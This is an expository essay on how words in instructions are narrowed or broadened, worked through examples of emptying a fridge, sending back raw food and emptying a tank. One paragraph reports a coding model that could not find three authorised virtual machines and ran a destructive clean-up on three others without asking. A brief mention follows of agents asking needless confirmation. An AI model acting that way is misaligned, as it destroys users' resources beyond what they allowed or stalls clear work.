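# Narrowing and Broadening of Word Meanings in Instructions

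## Word meanings, extensions and what counts as compliance

A speaker narrows a word by using it for only part of what it conventionally covers, and broadens it by using it for things it does not strictly cover. Linguists study both shifts in meaning in the field of lexical pragmatics. These shifts matter in instructions because what the hearer ought to do depends on what the words cover. For example, someone might send a household assistant this message: "Empty the fridge, throw out anything raw, clean the shelves and tell me when you're finished."

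The owner of the fridge might send this sentence on the morning when movers will carry the fridge away, or on the day before a two-week holiday. The assistant should do different things in the two cases.

| Word | Before the movers come | Before the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| "fridge" | The whole appliance, with its freezer compartment | The cool compartment; the frozen peas stay where they are |
| "empty" | Everything comes out, including the mustard and the ice trays | Whatever would go off within two weeks comes out; mustard, jam and unopened juice stay |
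| "raw" | Meat and fish, which would leak or spoil in a warm van; apples, carrots and lettuce go into a box | Meat and fish, but also lettuce and berries, which would rot |
| "clean" | Dry, with no crumbs or liquid | Free of anything that could grow mould, such as dried milk under a drawer |
| "finished" | The movers can lift the fridge, even if the food is still on the counter and the rubbish in the hall | The rubbish has left the house as well |

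Departures from the table can be different kinds of failure. If the assistant leaves the mustard in the door on the morning of the move, it has not done the job, because the fridge is not empty. If it takes the mustard out before the holiday, the fridge is still empty by the owner's standard, which both a bare fridge and a nearly bare one meet. The only harm is that the owner comes home to a warm jar on the counter. If the assistant throws out the carrots on the day of the move, it has gone beyond the order, and the owner cannot get them back.

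### The basic terms

The *encoded meaning* of a word is the meaning that the conventions of the language give it, before anyone adjusts it to the occasion. The encoded meaning of "raw" is roughly 'uncooked', and that of "empty" is roughly 'with nothing inside'. The *extension* of a word is the set of things it applies to. Going by encoded meanings alone, an uncooked carrot is in the extension of "raw", but a fridge with one jar in it is not in the extension of "empty". An *occasion of use* is one use of a word, with its speaker, hearer, setting and purpose. In *Relevance and lexical pragmatics*, Wilson (2003) similarly distinguishes the concept a word encodes from the concept a speaker communicates by using it, and holds that the two often differ.

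*Modulation* is the adjustment of a word's meaning to the occasion, by narrowing, broadening or both. *Lexical pragmatics*, a textbook chapter by Clark (2013), presents it as a routine part of understanding speech. The term comes from the philosopher François Recanati, who says speakers cannot do without modulation because they have a more or less fixed stock of words and an indefinite variety of things to talk about. In an example from his *Contextualism* (2010), a light lunch is not light in quite the way that a piece of luggage is. Much of the adjustment there comes from the neighbouring noun, and many theorists have described modulation as an effect of words on one another. But neighbouring words cannot explain every case, because each word in the fridge message has the same neighbours on both days. The difference there has to come from the situation and from what the assistant knows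 about it.

Recanati (2006), in *Predelli and García-Carpintero on Literal Meaning*, puts the idea into a formula for a phrase with two parts, *a* and *b*:

I(a^b) = f(g₁(I(a)), g₂(I(b)))

Here I(a) and I(b) are the meanings of the parts before adjustment, g₁ and g₂ are the adjustments that suit the occasion, and f is the rule that combines the results. Let *a* be "empty" and *b* be "the fridge". On the day of the move, the adjustments change almost nothing. "The fridge" means the whole appliance, and it is empty when it contains only air. Before the holiday, g₁ loosens "empty" to something like 'with nothing inside that will spoil', and g₂ narrows "the fridge" to its cool compartment. Recanati treats literal use as the special case in which an adjustment leaves a meaning unchanged. On his account, meanings are adjusted before they are combined, so one can examine each word's adjustment separately.

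An instruction's *compliance conditions* are what must be the case for a hearer to have carried it out. An imperative such as "Put on your hat" is neither true nor false, so Boisvert and Ludwig (2008), in *Semantics for Nondeclaratives*, give imperatives their own condition, defined in terms of truth. Each imperative has a declarative core. For example, the core of "Empty the fridge" is "You will empty the fridge". The audience obeys the imperative if and only if the audience makes the core true with the intention of fulfilling that utterance. If a flatmate happens to clear the fridge for a party, an assistant who was told to empty it has not obeyed, even though the fridge is empty. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, similarly identifies the content of an imperative clause with its "realization conditions".

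The requirement of intention is the same on both days, but the core differs because its words have different extensions. A word's place in the instruction also matters. Boisvert and Ludwig analyse "Invest every penny you earn" as an order about each thing *x*: if *x* is a penny you earn, invest *x*. Similarly, "throw out anything raw" means "if *x* is raw, throw out *x*". So "raw" picks out the objects that the order concerns, whereas "empty" and "clean" describe a state that the assistant has to bring about. Broadening "empty" therefore gives the assistant less to do, while broadening "raw" requires it to throw out more food.

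### What modulation is not

Other features of words can also leave a hearer unsure what to do, and it is easy to run them together with modulation.

Ambiguity is the simplest case. "Wait for me at the bank" has two readings because "bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial business. The hearer chooses between meanings that English already supplies. Modulation can still follow that choice. Someone who is short of cash and says "stop at the bank" may be content with a cash machine in a supermarket wall, though no one would list that as another meaning of "bank".

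Polysemy is closer to modulation. A polysemous word has several related, conventional senses. "Book" can mean a text or a physical object, and Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, cites a sentence that uses both senses: "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos." Hearers usually work out the sense from the surrounding words, so "summarise the book" concerns the text and "dust the book" the object. Psychologists have found some support for distinguishing polysemy from the ambiguity of words like "bank". In the experiments that Liu surveys, unrelated meanings inhibit one another, while related senses often make one another easier to access. However, distantly related senses behave more like unrelated meanings, so the boundary is not sharp.

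The boundary with modulation is not clean either. Liu suggests that the difference may only be how conventional the meaning is. English speakers already share the two senses of "book", whereas nobody has learned a sense of "empty" on which mustard does not count. But Wilson observes that a one-off adjustment can become frequent enough to turn into an extra sense. Wilson also argues that listing more senses for each word would not eliminate modulation, because each listed sense can itself be adjusted. The fridge example supports this, since 'uncooked' is a single sense of "raw" but covers different food on the two days.

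A vague word, such as "tall", has borderline cases, which are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside its extension. If a photographer asks the tall guests to stand at the back, a guest of middling height may not know whether to move, and even knowing everyone's exact height may not settle the question. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, treats vagueness and ambiguity as two distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation. Modulation differs from both, and can move a word's boundary without making it sharper. Once the assistant knows that the shelves must not go mouldy, "clean" has a standard suited to the holiday, but a faint greasy film may still be a borderline case under that standard.

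Words such as "I" and "here" change their reference from one use to the next by a fixed rule. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "here" to a place that depends on where the speaker is. When the message ends with "tell me", the assistant has to work out who sent it, since otherwise the order is incomplete. Recanati calls this filling-in saturation and distinguishes it from other adjustments by the fact that the word's conventional meaning requires it. The conventional meaning of "empty" doesn't require any adjustment, so an assistant who took the word strictly before the holiday would have a complete order, though not quite the one the owner had in mind.

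The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes another related phenomenon, generality. "Aunt" is general rather than ambiguous because it applies to both a mother's sister and a father's sister without specifying which. The entry also gives the example of someone who orders filet mignon without specifying whether it should be cooked or raw. The customer will protest if a waiter brings it raw, but not if a butcher hands it over raw. "Filet mignon" is general in both cases, but the waiter has to narrow it, and the customer's protest ("that's not what I meant") is some evidence that the narrowing was part of the request.

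### Acting on a reading

Someone who hears "the fridge is empty" need not decide whether the speaker was counting the mustard, unless something depends on it, but an assistant told to empty the fridge must either remove the jar or leave it there. Boisvert and Ludwig describe the general difference as one of direction of fit: a statement is meant to make the words match the world, and a directive is meant to make the world match the words. An assistant that mistakes what a word in an instruction covers can therefore do lasting damage before anybody notices that there were two readings.

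Hearers can interpret a word too strictly or too loosely, and the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. When someone asks an assistant to empty the fridge on the day of a move, a loose reading of "empty" can leave a jar inside to break, while a strict one takes an extra minute of carrying. Before a holiday, a strict reading may be the worse mistake if the assistant takes insulin out of the fridge door and leaves it on the counter for two weeks.

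Because of this inequality, the most probable reading is not always the one to act on. Suppose that before the holiday the assistant finds an expensive cured ham, which is uncooked but keeps for weeks, and thinks it 70 per cent likely that the owner meant "raw" to include it. If wrongly keeping the ham is a loss of 1 and wrongly throwing it out is a loss of 10, then keeping it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and throwing it out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The assistant should therefore keep the ham, even though the owner probably meant to include it. The numbers are invented, but the point holds whenever one error is hard to undo. The compliance conditions, however, depend only on what the speaker meant by a word, not on what the hearer would be wise to do about it.

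The same difficulty arises in software, where the losses can be larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a model that writes and runs code, lists "clean the folder" among simple instructions that can mask dangerous operations. A user may want a few temporary files deleted, but one of the commands the card names deletes every file that the version-control program Git is not tracking, which can include new work.

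In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI traced misbehaviour in coding partly to overeagerness and partly to reading instructions too permissively. The model assumed that it could do whatever the user had not explicitly ruled out. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. This fault is wider than misjudging what "clean" or "delete" covers, since ordinary broadening would not make one machine's name refer to another, but it does show the harm an overbroad reading can do.

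OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, in which an agent asks for confirmation of a task that is already clear. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. OpenAI says that when instructions leave room for interpretation, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. The same policy would be sensible for the household assistant, who might well ask about the ham but need not ask about the dried milk.

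The fridge message raises two questions. The first is how hearers settle what a word covers. The sentence would be the same on the day of the move as on the day before the holiday, yet most people would know what to do with the mustard in each case. Wilson argues that the hearer uses the encoded meaning and background knowledge to construct an ad hoc concept, one made for that occasion. The second question is whether words have a fixed coverage from which hearers start. Calling one use of "raw" narrow and another broad assumes that the word already has an extension to compare them with, and some philosophers doubt that ordinary words have one apart from the occasions on which people use them.

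## Narrowing and broadening, and whether they are one process

Let E be the set of things a word applies to by its encoded meaning alone, and C the set a speaker means by it on one occasion. In narrowing, C is only part of E, while in broadening, C contains all of E and more. It is usually easy to tell which has happened. It is harder to establish whether hearers work out C by one mental process or several, and linguists and philosophers disagree about it.

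### Narrowing

One of Wilson's examples is "All doctors drink." Everybody drinks liquids, so the speaker presumably means that doctors drink alcohol, or a good deal of it. In an instruction, misunderstanding this verb can be dangerous. If a pharmacist says "don't drink" when handing over tablets, the patient should avoid alcohol but can still drink water. If a nurse says it just before a general anaesthetic, the patient should not drink water either.

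"I have a temperature" would be trivial if the speaker meant any temperature, since every living body has one. The hearer takes the speaker to mean a temperature high enough to be worth mentioning, and how high that is depends on what they are discussing. A slight fever is high enough to be a good reason not to visit someone in hospital, but not to call an ambulance.

Hearers can also narrow the same word in different directions. Wilson uses "bird" in four sentences: a bird perches on a gardener's spade, birds wheel above the waves, an invisible bird sings high in the sky, and at Christmas the bird is delicious. A British reader will probably think of a robin, gulls, a skylark and a turkey. The encoded meaning of "bird" is the same in all four sentences, but each is about a different kind of bird.

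Speakers can even narrow one word in two ways within a single sentence. Carston, in *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, imagines a witness at the trial of a man accused of murdering his wife. Asked about the man's state of mind before the killing, the witness replies, "He was upset but he wasn't upset." By encoded meaning alone this is a contradiction, but nobody in court would hear it as one, because the second "upset" means something like 'upset enough to kill'. This narrowing is hard to treat as an extra message on top of what the witness asserted, since without it the assertion could not be true.

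If asked beforehand, the speaker in these examples would probably agree that water or turkeys do not count. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a speaker who has not considered the matter. Someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. Presumably the speaker need not have. The protest still seems fair, which suggests that speakers can narrow a word without thinking of what they exclude.

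One could object that the word "game" covered gambling with dice all along, and that the mistake was to ignore a separate rule about what is suitable for children. The wording of the protest is evidence against this, but not decisive evidence, since people also say "I didn't mean that" when they only regret how they phrased an order. Whether the speaker narrowed "game" determines whether Wittgenstein has carried out the order in an objectionable way or has not carried it out at all.

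### Kinds of broadening

In an *approximation*, the speaker applies a word with a strict meaning to things that come close to satisfying it. Wilson applies "flat" to an ironing board, a garden, a neighbourhood, a country and the Earth. A lump the size of a fist would make an ironing board useless, but a garden with several such lumps may be flat enough for a picnic table, and a flat country can have hills. *Truthfulness and Relevance* (Wilson and Sperber, 2002) gives the example of two rather unfit people planning a cycling holiday, one of whom recommends Holland because "Holland is flat." The other can conclude that there will be no mountain roads. The strict meaning would also imply that Holland has no hills at all, which is false, but a person planning a holiday is unlikely to draw that conclusion.

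*Hyperbole*, or exaggeration, takes a word further from its strict meaning. A diner who says "This steak is raw" usually knows the steak has been on a grill. Carston takes the diner to mean that it is much less cooked than they wanted. The hearer reaches this reading by dropping 'uncooked', a defining feature of the encoded concept.

In *category extension*, speakers use the name of a prominent member of a category for other members too. People in Britain, for example, use the brand name Hoover as a verb and "hoover" the stairs with any make of vacuum cleaner. During Wimbledon in 2003, many commentators called Roger Federer "the new Sampras". They were placing him in a category of gifted players of which Pete Sampras was the obvious example. This was not approximation, because they did not think that Federer was very nearly Sampras.

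Speakers can use the same brand name loosely or strictly, as Wilson and Sperber show with a request. Jane, waiting for a film to start, tells Jack that she has a terrible cold and needs a Kleenex. Any paper tissue will do. But if she says it while angrily throwing away tissues of another brand, Jack will have to find a real Kleenex.

Wilson treats *metaphor* as a more radical category extension. When someone calls Mary a violet, "violet" covers delicate and easily overlooked things in general, including the flowers. This account fits "Mary is a bulldozer" less well. A human bulldozer disregards other people's feelings, and an earth-moving machine does not obviously do that. The category that includes Mary may therefore not include any actual bulldozers, in which case C does not contain E and the metaphor is not strictly broadening.

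These kinds have no sharp boundaries between them. A cook who says "The water is boiling" of a pan at 100 degrees Celsius is speaking literally, and one who says it at 97 degrees is approximating. A bather who says it of a bath at 45 degrees is exaggerating. Wilson points out that a range of borderline cases lies between clear approximation and clear hyperbole, and any temperature chosen to divide them would be arbitrary.

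Some examples connect hyperbole to metaphor, though the temperature one does not. Someone who says "That book puts me to sleep" may have fallen asleep over it, felt a little drowsy, or just found it dull. It is hard to say at what point the sentence stops being an exaggeration and becomes a metaphor. Wilson also notes that the psychologist Sam Glucksberg classifies sentences that extend a category, like the one about Sampras, as metaphors.

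### "Take back anything raw"

Suppose the diner with the underdone steak now tells the waiter, "Take back anything raw." The earlier remark only required the waiter to understand something about one steak. The order requires the waiter to sort all the dishes, and the result depends on how the waiter interprets "raw". In the last column of the table, the speaker is instead a pregnant guest who has just explained that she has to avoid raw meat.

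| Dish | Encoded meaning alone | Complaint about the cooking | Pregnant guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak ordered well done, red inside | Stays | Goes back | Goes back |
| Steak ordered rare, red inside | Stays | Stays | Goes back |
| Steak tartare (uncooked minced beef) | Goes back | Stays | Goes back |
| Green salad | Goes back | Stays | Stays |

A waiter who went by the encoded meaning, 'uncooked', would take away the tartare and the salad and leave the only dish the diner was complaining about. The diner means something like 'less cooked than it ought to be'. That is broader than 'uncooked' because it covers a steak that has spent some minutes on the grill, and narrower because it leaves out food that nobody intended to cook. The two sets of food overlap, since an uncooked sausage belongs to both, but neither contains the other.

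Wilson credits Carston with the observation that narrowing and broadening can combine in one word. Metaphors provide further cases. *Ad hoc concepts and the relevance heuristics* discusses "Caroline is a princess", said to convey that Caroline has the good looks people associate with princesses. A speaker who says this of a commoner broadens "princess" beyond royalty, but also narrows it, since not every real princess is good-looking.

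### Separate explanations

Many theorists have explained narrowing and broadening by different mechanisms. For narrowing, the linguist Stephen Levinson proposed a default inference, which hearers draw automatically unless the context blocks it. His rule of thumb is "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified." Someone who hears that Mary is a working mother will therefore assume that she is bringing up young children and has a paid job outside the home, not just that she has a child and works.

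Levinson bases this rule on a more general one, the I-principle ("I" for informativeness). The hearer should amplify what the speaker said by finding the most specific interpretation, up to the point the hearer thinks the speaker intended. This is meant to cover less stereotypical cases such as "I have a temperature".

The linguist Laurence Horn has a related principle for speakers, R: "Say no more than you must." Someone who says "He broke a finger" need not add that the finger was his own, because the hearer will assume it. By the same reasoning, a host who asks whether the guests drink can leave out "alcohol". Horn balances R with an opposing principle, Q, that speakers should say as much as they can. R can explain why ordinary narrowings come so easily, and it does not require Levinson's further assumption that an expression has one preferred reading whatever the context.

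Figures of speech have had a quite different explanation, which comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. He held that conversation depends on a number of maxims, one of which is "Do not say what you believe to be false." A speaker who uses hyperbole or metaphor breaks this maxim openly. When the diner says that a visibly grilled steak is raw, the hearer's reasoning on Grice's account runs roughly as follows:

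1. The diner has said, literally, that the steak is uncooked.
2. The diner obviously does not believe this, and knows that it is obvious.
3. The diner is nevertheless trying to tell me something true.
4. So the diner must mean some related claim that the diner does believe.

For hyperbole, the related claim is weaker, in this case that the steak is underdone. For metaphor, it is a comparison in which Mary resembles a bulldozer in some respects. Grice calls a claim that a speaker conveys indirectly like this an *implicature* and does not count it as part of what the speaker says. Approximations fit neither Levinson's scheme nor Grice's, and some philosophers explain them by standards of precision that vary with context.

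### Objections to default narrowing

Wilson's main objection to Levinson is that hearers narrow the same word to different degrees and in different directions. "Drink" can be narrowed to alcohol, or further to large amounts of alcohol. The four birds differ from one another, and the one at Christmas is not a typical bird. Even when hearers rely on a stereotype, the context affects which one they use. "John is an Englishman" suggests something different in a conversation about cooking than in one about cricket or seduction. Sometimes the speaker has an ideal in mind rather than a typical case, as in "Churchill was a man."

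Levinson accepts that these inferences depend on context, but maintains that they are defaults "at a sufficient level of abstraction". This may well be right, since a preference for the typical case could be universal even though what is typical varies. But a default that abstract is not enough to work out what to do with the tartare.

A more serious difficulty, to my mind the decisive one for any general theory, would be circularity.

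Under the I-principle, hearers stop narrowing at the point the speaker intended, but a theory of narrowing should explain how they recognise that point.

Defaults might still be useful because they save effort, which was Levinson's main reason for proposing them. Patricia Kolaiti and Wilson tested this on the phrase "red eyes" in the Bank of English, a 56-million-word collection of texts, as Wilson (2016) reports in *Relevance Theory*. In roughly half of the cases, the eyes belonged to people who had been crying, were tired or ill, or had a similar problem, so a default reading would have helped. The other half included animals, insects, supernatural beings and people in flash photographs, and in those cases a default would have misled the hearer.

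Whether defaults save effort at that rate depends on three quantities: the effort of applying the default (*d*), the extra effort of cancelling it and starting again (*r*), and the effort of working out the meaning from context every time (*c*). If the default fails half the time, it takes an average effort of *d* + *r*/2, so it saves effort only if *d* + *r*/2 is less than *c*. The corpus gives the failure rate but not *d*, *r* or *c*, and it concerns a single phrase, so the result does not refute Levinson. Kolaiti and Wilson conclude only that it is far from obvious that defaults are more economical.

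### Objections to Grice's account of figures of speech

Wilson argues, against Grice, that there is no cut-off between loose and figurative use. A dentist who tells a patient, "The injection will be painless," may mean that there will be no pain, almost no pain, or less pain than the patient fears. These interpretations shade into one another as the pain increases. But on Grice's account, an approximation is a genuine assertion, whereas a hyperbole only implicates something. If so, a tiny increase in pain should at some point make the patient switch from one kind of interpretation to the other. Wilson knows of no experimental evidence for such a switch.

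Some metaphors do not involve a falsehood. "Mary is no angel" is true of every human being called Mary, so the hearer has no broken maxim to explain. Also, if Grice's reasoning describes what goes on in hearers' minds, they should consider the literal meaning first and reject it before they look for another. Wilson cites experiments by Glucksberg and by another psychologist, Raymond Gibbs, as evidence that they need not. Someone who hears "That book puts me to sleep" may never wonder whether the speaker actually fell asleep.

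Wilson and Sperber see another problem with Grice's notion of saying. If saying something means committing to its truth, the diner who calls a grilled steak raw has not said that it is uncooked, and so has not broken the maxim. If saying something means only putting it into words, the diner has broken the maxim, and the implicature does not repair or excuse the violation. Grice himself wavered, writing in places that a speaker who uses a figure of speech merely makes "as if to say" something. Wilson and Sperber also ask why a speaker who wants to be clear, as Grice's other maxims require, would call someone a genius to convey that they are very clever.

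Instructions are even harder for Grice's account to explain. An order is neither true nor false, so the diner who says "Take back anything raw" cannot be saying something blatantly false. Having the waiter look instead for orders that the diner could not seriously be giving does not repair the account, because the waiter could take back the salad and the tartare, and some diners might want that. The complaint about the steak makes the strict reading unlikely, and the waiter can use that complaint directly, without first noticing a violation of any maxim.

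### The case for a single process

Wilson concludes that narrowing, approximation, hyperbole and metaphor are convenient names for different results of one process, not natural kinds (categories that correspond to real divisions in how the mind works). In every case the hearer builds an ad hoc concept that makes the utterance relevant in the way the hearer expected. This concept may be narrower than the one the word encodes, broader, or both.

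The waiter's task offers some support for the view that narrowing and broadening are one process. The waiter takes the salad out of the extension of "raw" and brings the red steak in, and both changes follow from the single thought that the diner is unhappy with the cooking. A theory with a separate mechanism for each change would have to explain why the two work so well together.

In experiments that Wilson cites, Eve Clark and Herbert Clark, and later Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, found that people understand verbs newly coined from nouns as easily as regular verbs. An example is "The newspaper boy porched the newspaper." Hearers cannot have learned a stereotype of porching, so they must be able to build a suitable meaning on the spot. This shows that they have the flexible ability Wilson's theory requires, but not that they use it for every word.

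### Replies

A smooth range of cases does not prove that a single process handles all of them. Speed on foot also varies smoothly, but Wilson and Sperber themselves observe, in discussing the word "run", that walking and running differ sharply. Both of a runner's feet leave the ground at each step, while a walker always has at least one foot on it. Hearers could likewise switch from one way of interpreting "boiling" to another somewhere between the pan and the bath, perhaps not always at the same temperature. Only evidence about how people process such sentences could rule this out. Nobody has found such a switch, which modestly supports Wilson's view.

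One can also reject Grice's account without treating all adjustments of meaning as one process. Recanati (2003), in *Primary pragmatic processes*, distinguishes enrichment, loosening and transfer. The first two correspond roughly to narrowing and broadening. In transfer, a speaker uses a word for something connected with what it normally refers to, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich". Recanati holds that hearers make all these adjustments before they identify the proposition the speaker expressed, whereas they derive implicatures from that proposition. On this view, as on Wilson's, that the steak is underdone is part of what the diner says.

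Wilson's own theory raises another problem. If hearers save effort wherever they can, they might be expected to try the encoded meaning first, since hearing the word has already brought it to mind. Wilson raised this puzzle in 2011. *Ad hoc concepts and the relevance heuristics* judges Wilson and Carston's answers to be rather post hoc, and traces the puzzle to their assumption that a concept is an atom, a unit without parts. If a word instead gives access to a range of potential meaning, there is no ready-made concept for the hearer to try first. That would remove the puzzle, but it would make narrowing and broadening harder to define, because both are departures from an encoded extension, and a range of potential meaning may not have a definite extension.

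Bardzokas (2023), in *Narrowed and Broadened Concepts*, argues that the single-process theory is not unified enough. Relevance theorists divide the content of a concept into logical information, such as that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and encyclopaedic information, such as that many bachelors are young and free to marry. Someone who hears "I want to meet some bachelors" keeps the logical part and selects from the encyclopaedic part, while someone who hears a diner call a grilled steak raw drops the logical part. These look like two operations, though the theory treats them as one. Bardzokas would give up the distinction, along with the words "narrowing" and "broadening".

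The terms "narrowing" and "broadening" seem worth keeping because they can describe how the set C differs from the set E, even if hearers do the same thing in both cases. That description is useful to people who carry out orders. For example, a waiter takes away a salad that someone wanted if he fails to narrow "raw", and leaves a bad steak on the table if he fails to broaden it.

The philosopher Ernie Lepore and the cognitive scientist Matthew Stone reject more of this account. In *Imagination and Convention* (2015), they argue that the conventions of language settle much more of what speakers communicate than Grice or the relevance theorists allow. In their view, the hearer often chooses among meanings the language already provides. This is plausible for some of the examples above. Dictionaries list 'take alcohol' as a sense of "drink", and "have a temperature" is a set phrase for having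 a fever, so a hearer may only need to pick the right sense.

Carston, in *Ad Hoc Concepts, Polysemy and the Lexicon*, traces much polysemy to occasion-specific senses. This is compatible with Lepore and Stone's view of how hearers now interpret "drink", but their view is harder to extend to the other cases. No dictionary has a sense of "game" that leaves out gambling with dice, or a sense of "raw" that includes a rare steak but leaves out a salad. One could add such senses, but the list would grow with every new purpose a speaker might have.

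Lepore and Stone follow the philosopher Donald Davidson on metaphor. Davidson argued that a metaphor does not always have a definite content that the speaker wants to convey and the hearer has to grasp. On his view, the speaker invites the hearer to see one thing as another, but does not communicate what the hearer then notices. *Lexical pragmatics and implicit communication* concedes part of this, since what speakers convey is more specific in some cases than in others, and argues that a theory of communication should cover the whole range.

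Orders give some reason to side with the chapter. If a manager tells a colleague not to be a bulldozer in tomorrow's meeting, and the colleague shouts everyone down, the colleague has plainly disobeyed. It may be unclear whether one interruption would also count as disobedience, and Davidson could fairly say that the manager had no exact boundary in mind. The order "Take back anything raw" is even clearer. A waiter who leaves the underdone steak on the table has not carried it out, so the diner must have communicated more than an invitation to think of the steak in a certain way.

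## Strict words used loosely: "empty", "clean" and "finished"

Someone who calls a fridge "empty" when it still has a jar of mustard in it is approximating, and so broadening the word, only if "empty" encodes 'containing nothing'. If it encodes something like 'containing little enough for present purposes', the speaker has not broadened it.

The same doubt arises over an order. A worker told to empty a fuel tank pumps until the pump draws only air, which leaves a film of fuel on the walls. It is unclear whether the worker has done what the words require or only something close to it that nobody minds.

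### Scales and their endpoints

Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat adjectives such as "tall" and "empty" as measurements. "Tall" assigns each thing a height, and the possible heights, in order, form its scale. A thing is tall if its height exceeds a standard, which depends on what the speaker is comparing it with. "Expensive" works the same way. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with other things named Pathfinder, such as compasses and mountain bikes.

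Absolute adjectives have a standard at one end of the scale. Let m(x) be the degree to which *x* has the property, and s(c) the standard in context *c*:

- *x* is tall if m(x) > s(c).
- *x* is dirty if m(x) > min, so any dirt will do.
- *x* is clean, or empty, if m(x) = max.

Modifiers show whether an adjective's scale has endpoints. "Completely" and "almost" require a scale with a maximum, and "slightly" requires one with a minimum.

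| Word | Ends of its scale | "slightly" | "completely" | "almost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tall" | Neither | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| "dirty" | Bottom only | Fine | Odd | Odd |
| "clean" | Top only | Odd | Fine | Fine |
| "empty" | Both | Should be fine | Fine | Fine |

The classification of the four scales follows *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes*, which uses "perfectly" where the table has "completely". The tests can fail. "Slightly empty" is awkward English, although "half empty" is normal and also requires a scale with two ends. "Completely" sometimes means 'very'. Kennedy and McNally's example is a speaker who is totally intrigued by bowling but has a friend who is even more intrigued. If a higher degree is possible, the modifier is not marking an endpoint.

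"Clean" and "dirty" are opposites on the same scale, and the maximum for "clean" is the minimum for "dirty", so a plate that isn't completely clean is at least slightly dirty. In principle, then, "Wash the dirty plates and put the clean ones away" covers every plate. By contrast, "Send the tall children to the back and the short ones to the front" leaves children of medium height where they are.

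Comparisons give a further test. If the floor is drier than the worktop, the worktop is not (completely) dry, but one rod can be longer than another without either being long. Siu, in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, discusses a sentence saying that two towels are both clean but the red one is cleaner than the blue one. On Kennedy and McNally's account this is a contradiction, yet it sounds sensible. They could reply that the speaker first uses "clean" loosely and then compares the towels more strictly. That is possible, but the same sentence about two empty glasses sounds worse, so the case for a strict maximum seems weaker for "clean" than for "empty".

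### "Finished" and its missing activity

"Finished" comes from a verb, and Kennedy and McNally argue that adjectives formed from verbs take their scales from the events the verbs describe. When people load a truck with hay, each stage of the loading corresponds to a degree to which the truck is loaded. The loading has a beginning and an end, so the truck can be half loaded or fully loaded. Needing has no such end, so a drought can make rain more and more needed but never "completely needed".

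This account extends to "finished", except that "finished", unlike "loaded", does not specify which activity to measure. A painter may call a room finished when the last coat is on, but the person who hangs the curtains also needs the paint to be dry, and the owner wants the masking tape off the windows. All of them can say "almost finished" with different endpoints in mind. They might even agree that the room is 90 per cent finished but disagree about what is left to do, which is one reason software teams often write down beforehand what "done" includes.

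Arguments about "finished" are often about which activity has ended, rather than how precisely the word is used. With "empty", precision is the issue, since a tank with a film of fuel in it is very nearly empty. But when a room's walls are still wet, the painting is finished and the drying is not. The hearer has to supply the activity, which looks more like Recanati's saturation than like broadening.

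The meaning of "finished" also depends on who or what it describes. A baker may be finished when the loaves go into the oven, even though the bread still has to bake. Watching has no endpoint of its own, so a sensible hearer who is told "Watch the door and tell me when you're finished" asks how long to watch.

Even when speaker and hearer agree on the activity, either can use "finished" loosely. A carpenter may call a bookcase finished with one screw still to go in. Kennedy and McNally think that people rarely use the related word "complete" this loosely. They find it odd to say that a paper is complete and then add that the conclusion remains to be written.

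### Unger's argument that hardly anything is empty

The philosopher Peter Unger used absolute terms to defend scepticism. As Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism"*, Unger defines "flat" negatively, as 'not at all bumpy', and treats "certain" as absolute in the same way. He argues that knowledge requires certainty and that some doubt is always possible, so people know hardly anything.

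Applied to "empty", the argument runs as follows:

1. An empty tank contains nothing whatever.
2. So no tank can be emptier than an empty one.
3. For almost any tank, there could be another that is emptier.
4. So almost no tank is empty.

The third premise is easy to support. Someone who calls the drained tank empty will probably agree that it would be emptier if a worker also wiped it dry, and emptier still if a pump removed most of the air. On this view the worker has not emptied the tank, and nobody in an ordinary workshop could. Unger can still allow that calling it empty is useful loose talk.

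The first premise combines the claim that the standard for "empty" is the end of a scale with the claim that a tank reaches that end only when it contains nothing, not even air.

Kennedy and McNally support the first claim with a joke in which a host offers another beer to a guest whose glass is empty, and the guest objects that there are still a few drops in it. They argue that the joke depends on "empty" strictly meaning 100 per cent empty. But a guest could make much the same joke by objecting that the glass is full of air, and it would be rash to conclude from this that "empty" means a vacuum. One could keep the endpoint and measure only the relevant contents, such as fuel in a tank or beer in a glass. This would exclude air, but the film of fuel would still count as contents.

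### Changing standards or tolerated falsehoods

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, accepts Unger's premise that "flat" is absolute but not his sceptical conclusion. Lewis compares a conversation to a game with a running score that includes the current standard of precision. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standard is low, and "France is hexagonal" is true enough too. If someone points out how Italy differs from a boot, the standard rises, and France no longer counts as hexagonal.

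Lewis calls this a rule of accommodation. The standard moves to whatever level makes the latest remark acceptable. Suppose a person calls the pavement flat, and Unger replies that a desk is flatter. The reply is acceptable only if small bumps matter, so the standard rises and the pavement no longer counts as flat. But the first remark was true enough when the person made it, just as "It is morning" is true when someone says it in the morning, even though afternoon comes later.

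On this account, the worker emptied the tank if a film of fuel was too little to count under the standard in force when the order was given. An inspector who later shines a torch inside and says "That's not empty" may also be right under a higher standard, but that doesn't show that the worker disobeyed. Lewis observes that standards rise more easily than they fall, and that raising them seems commendable even when it interferes with the purpose of the conversation. This may explain why the inspector would tend to win the argument.

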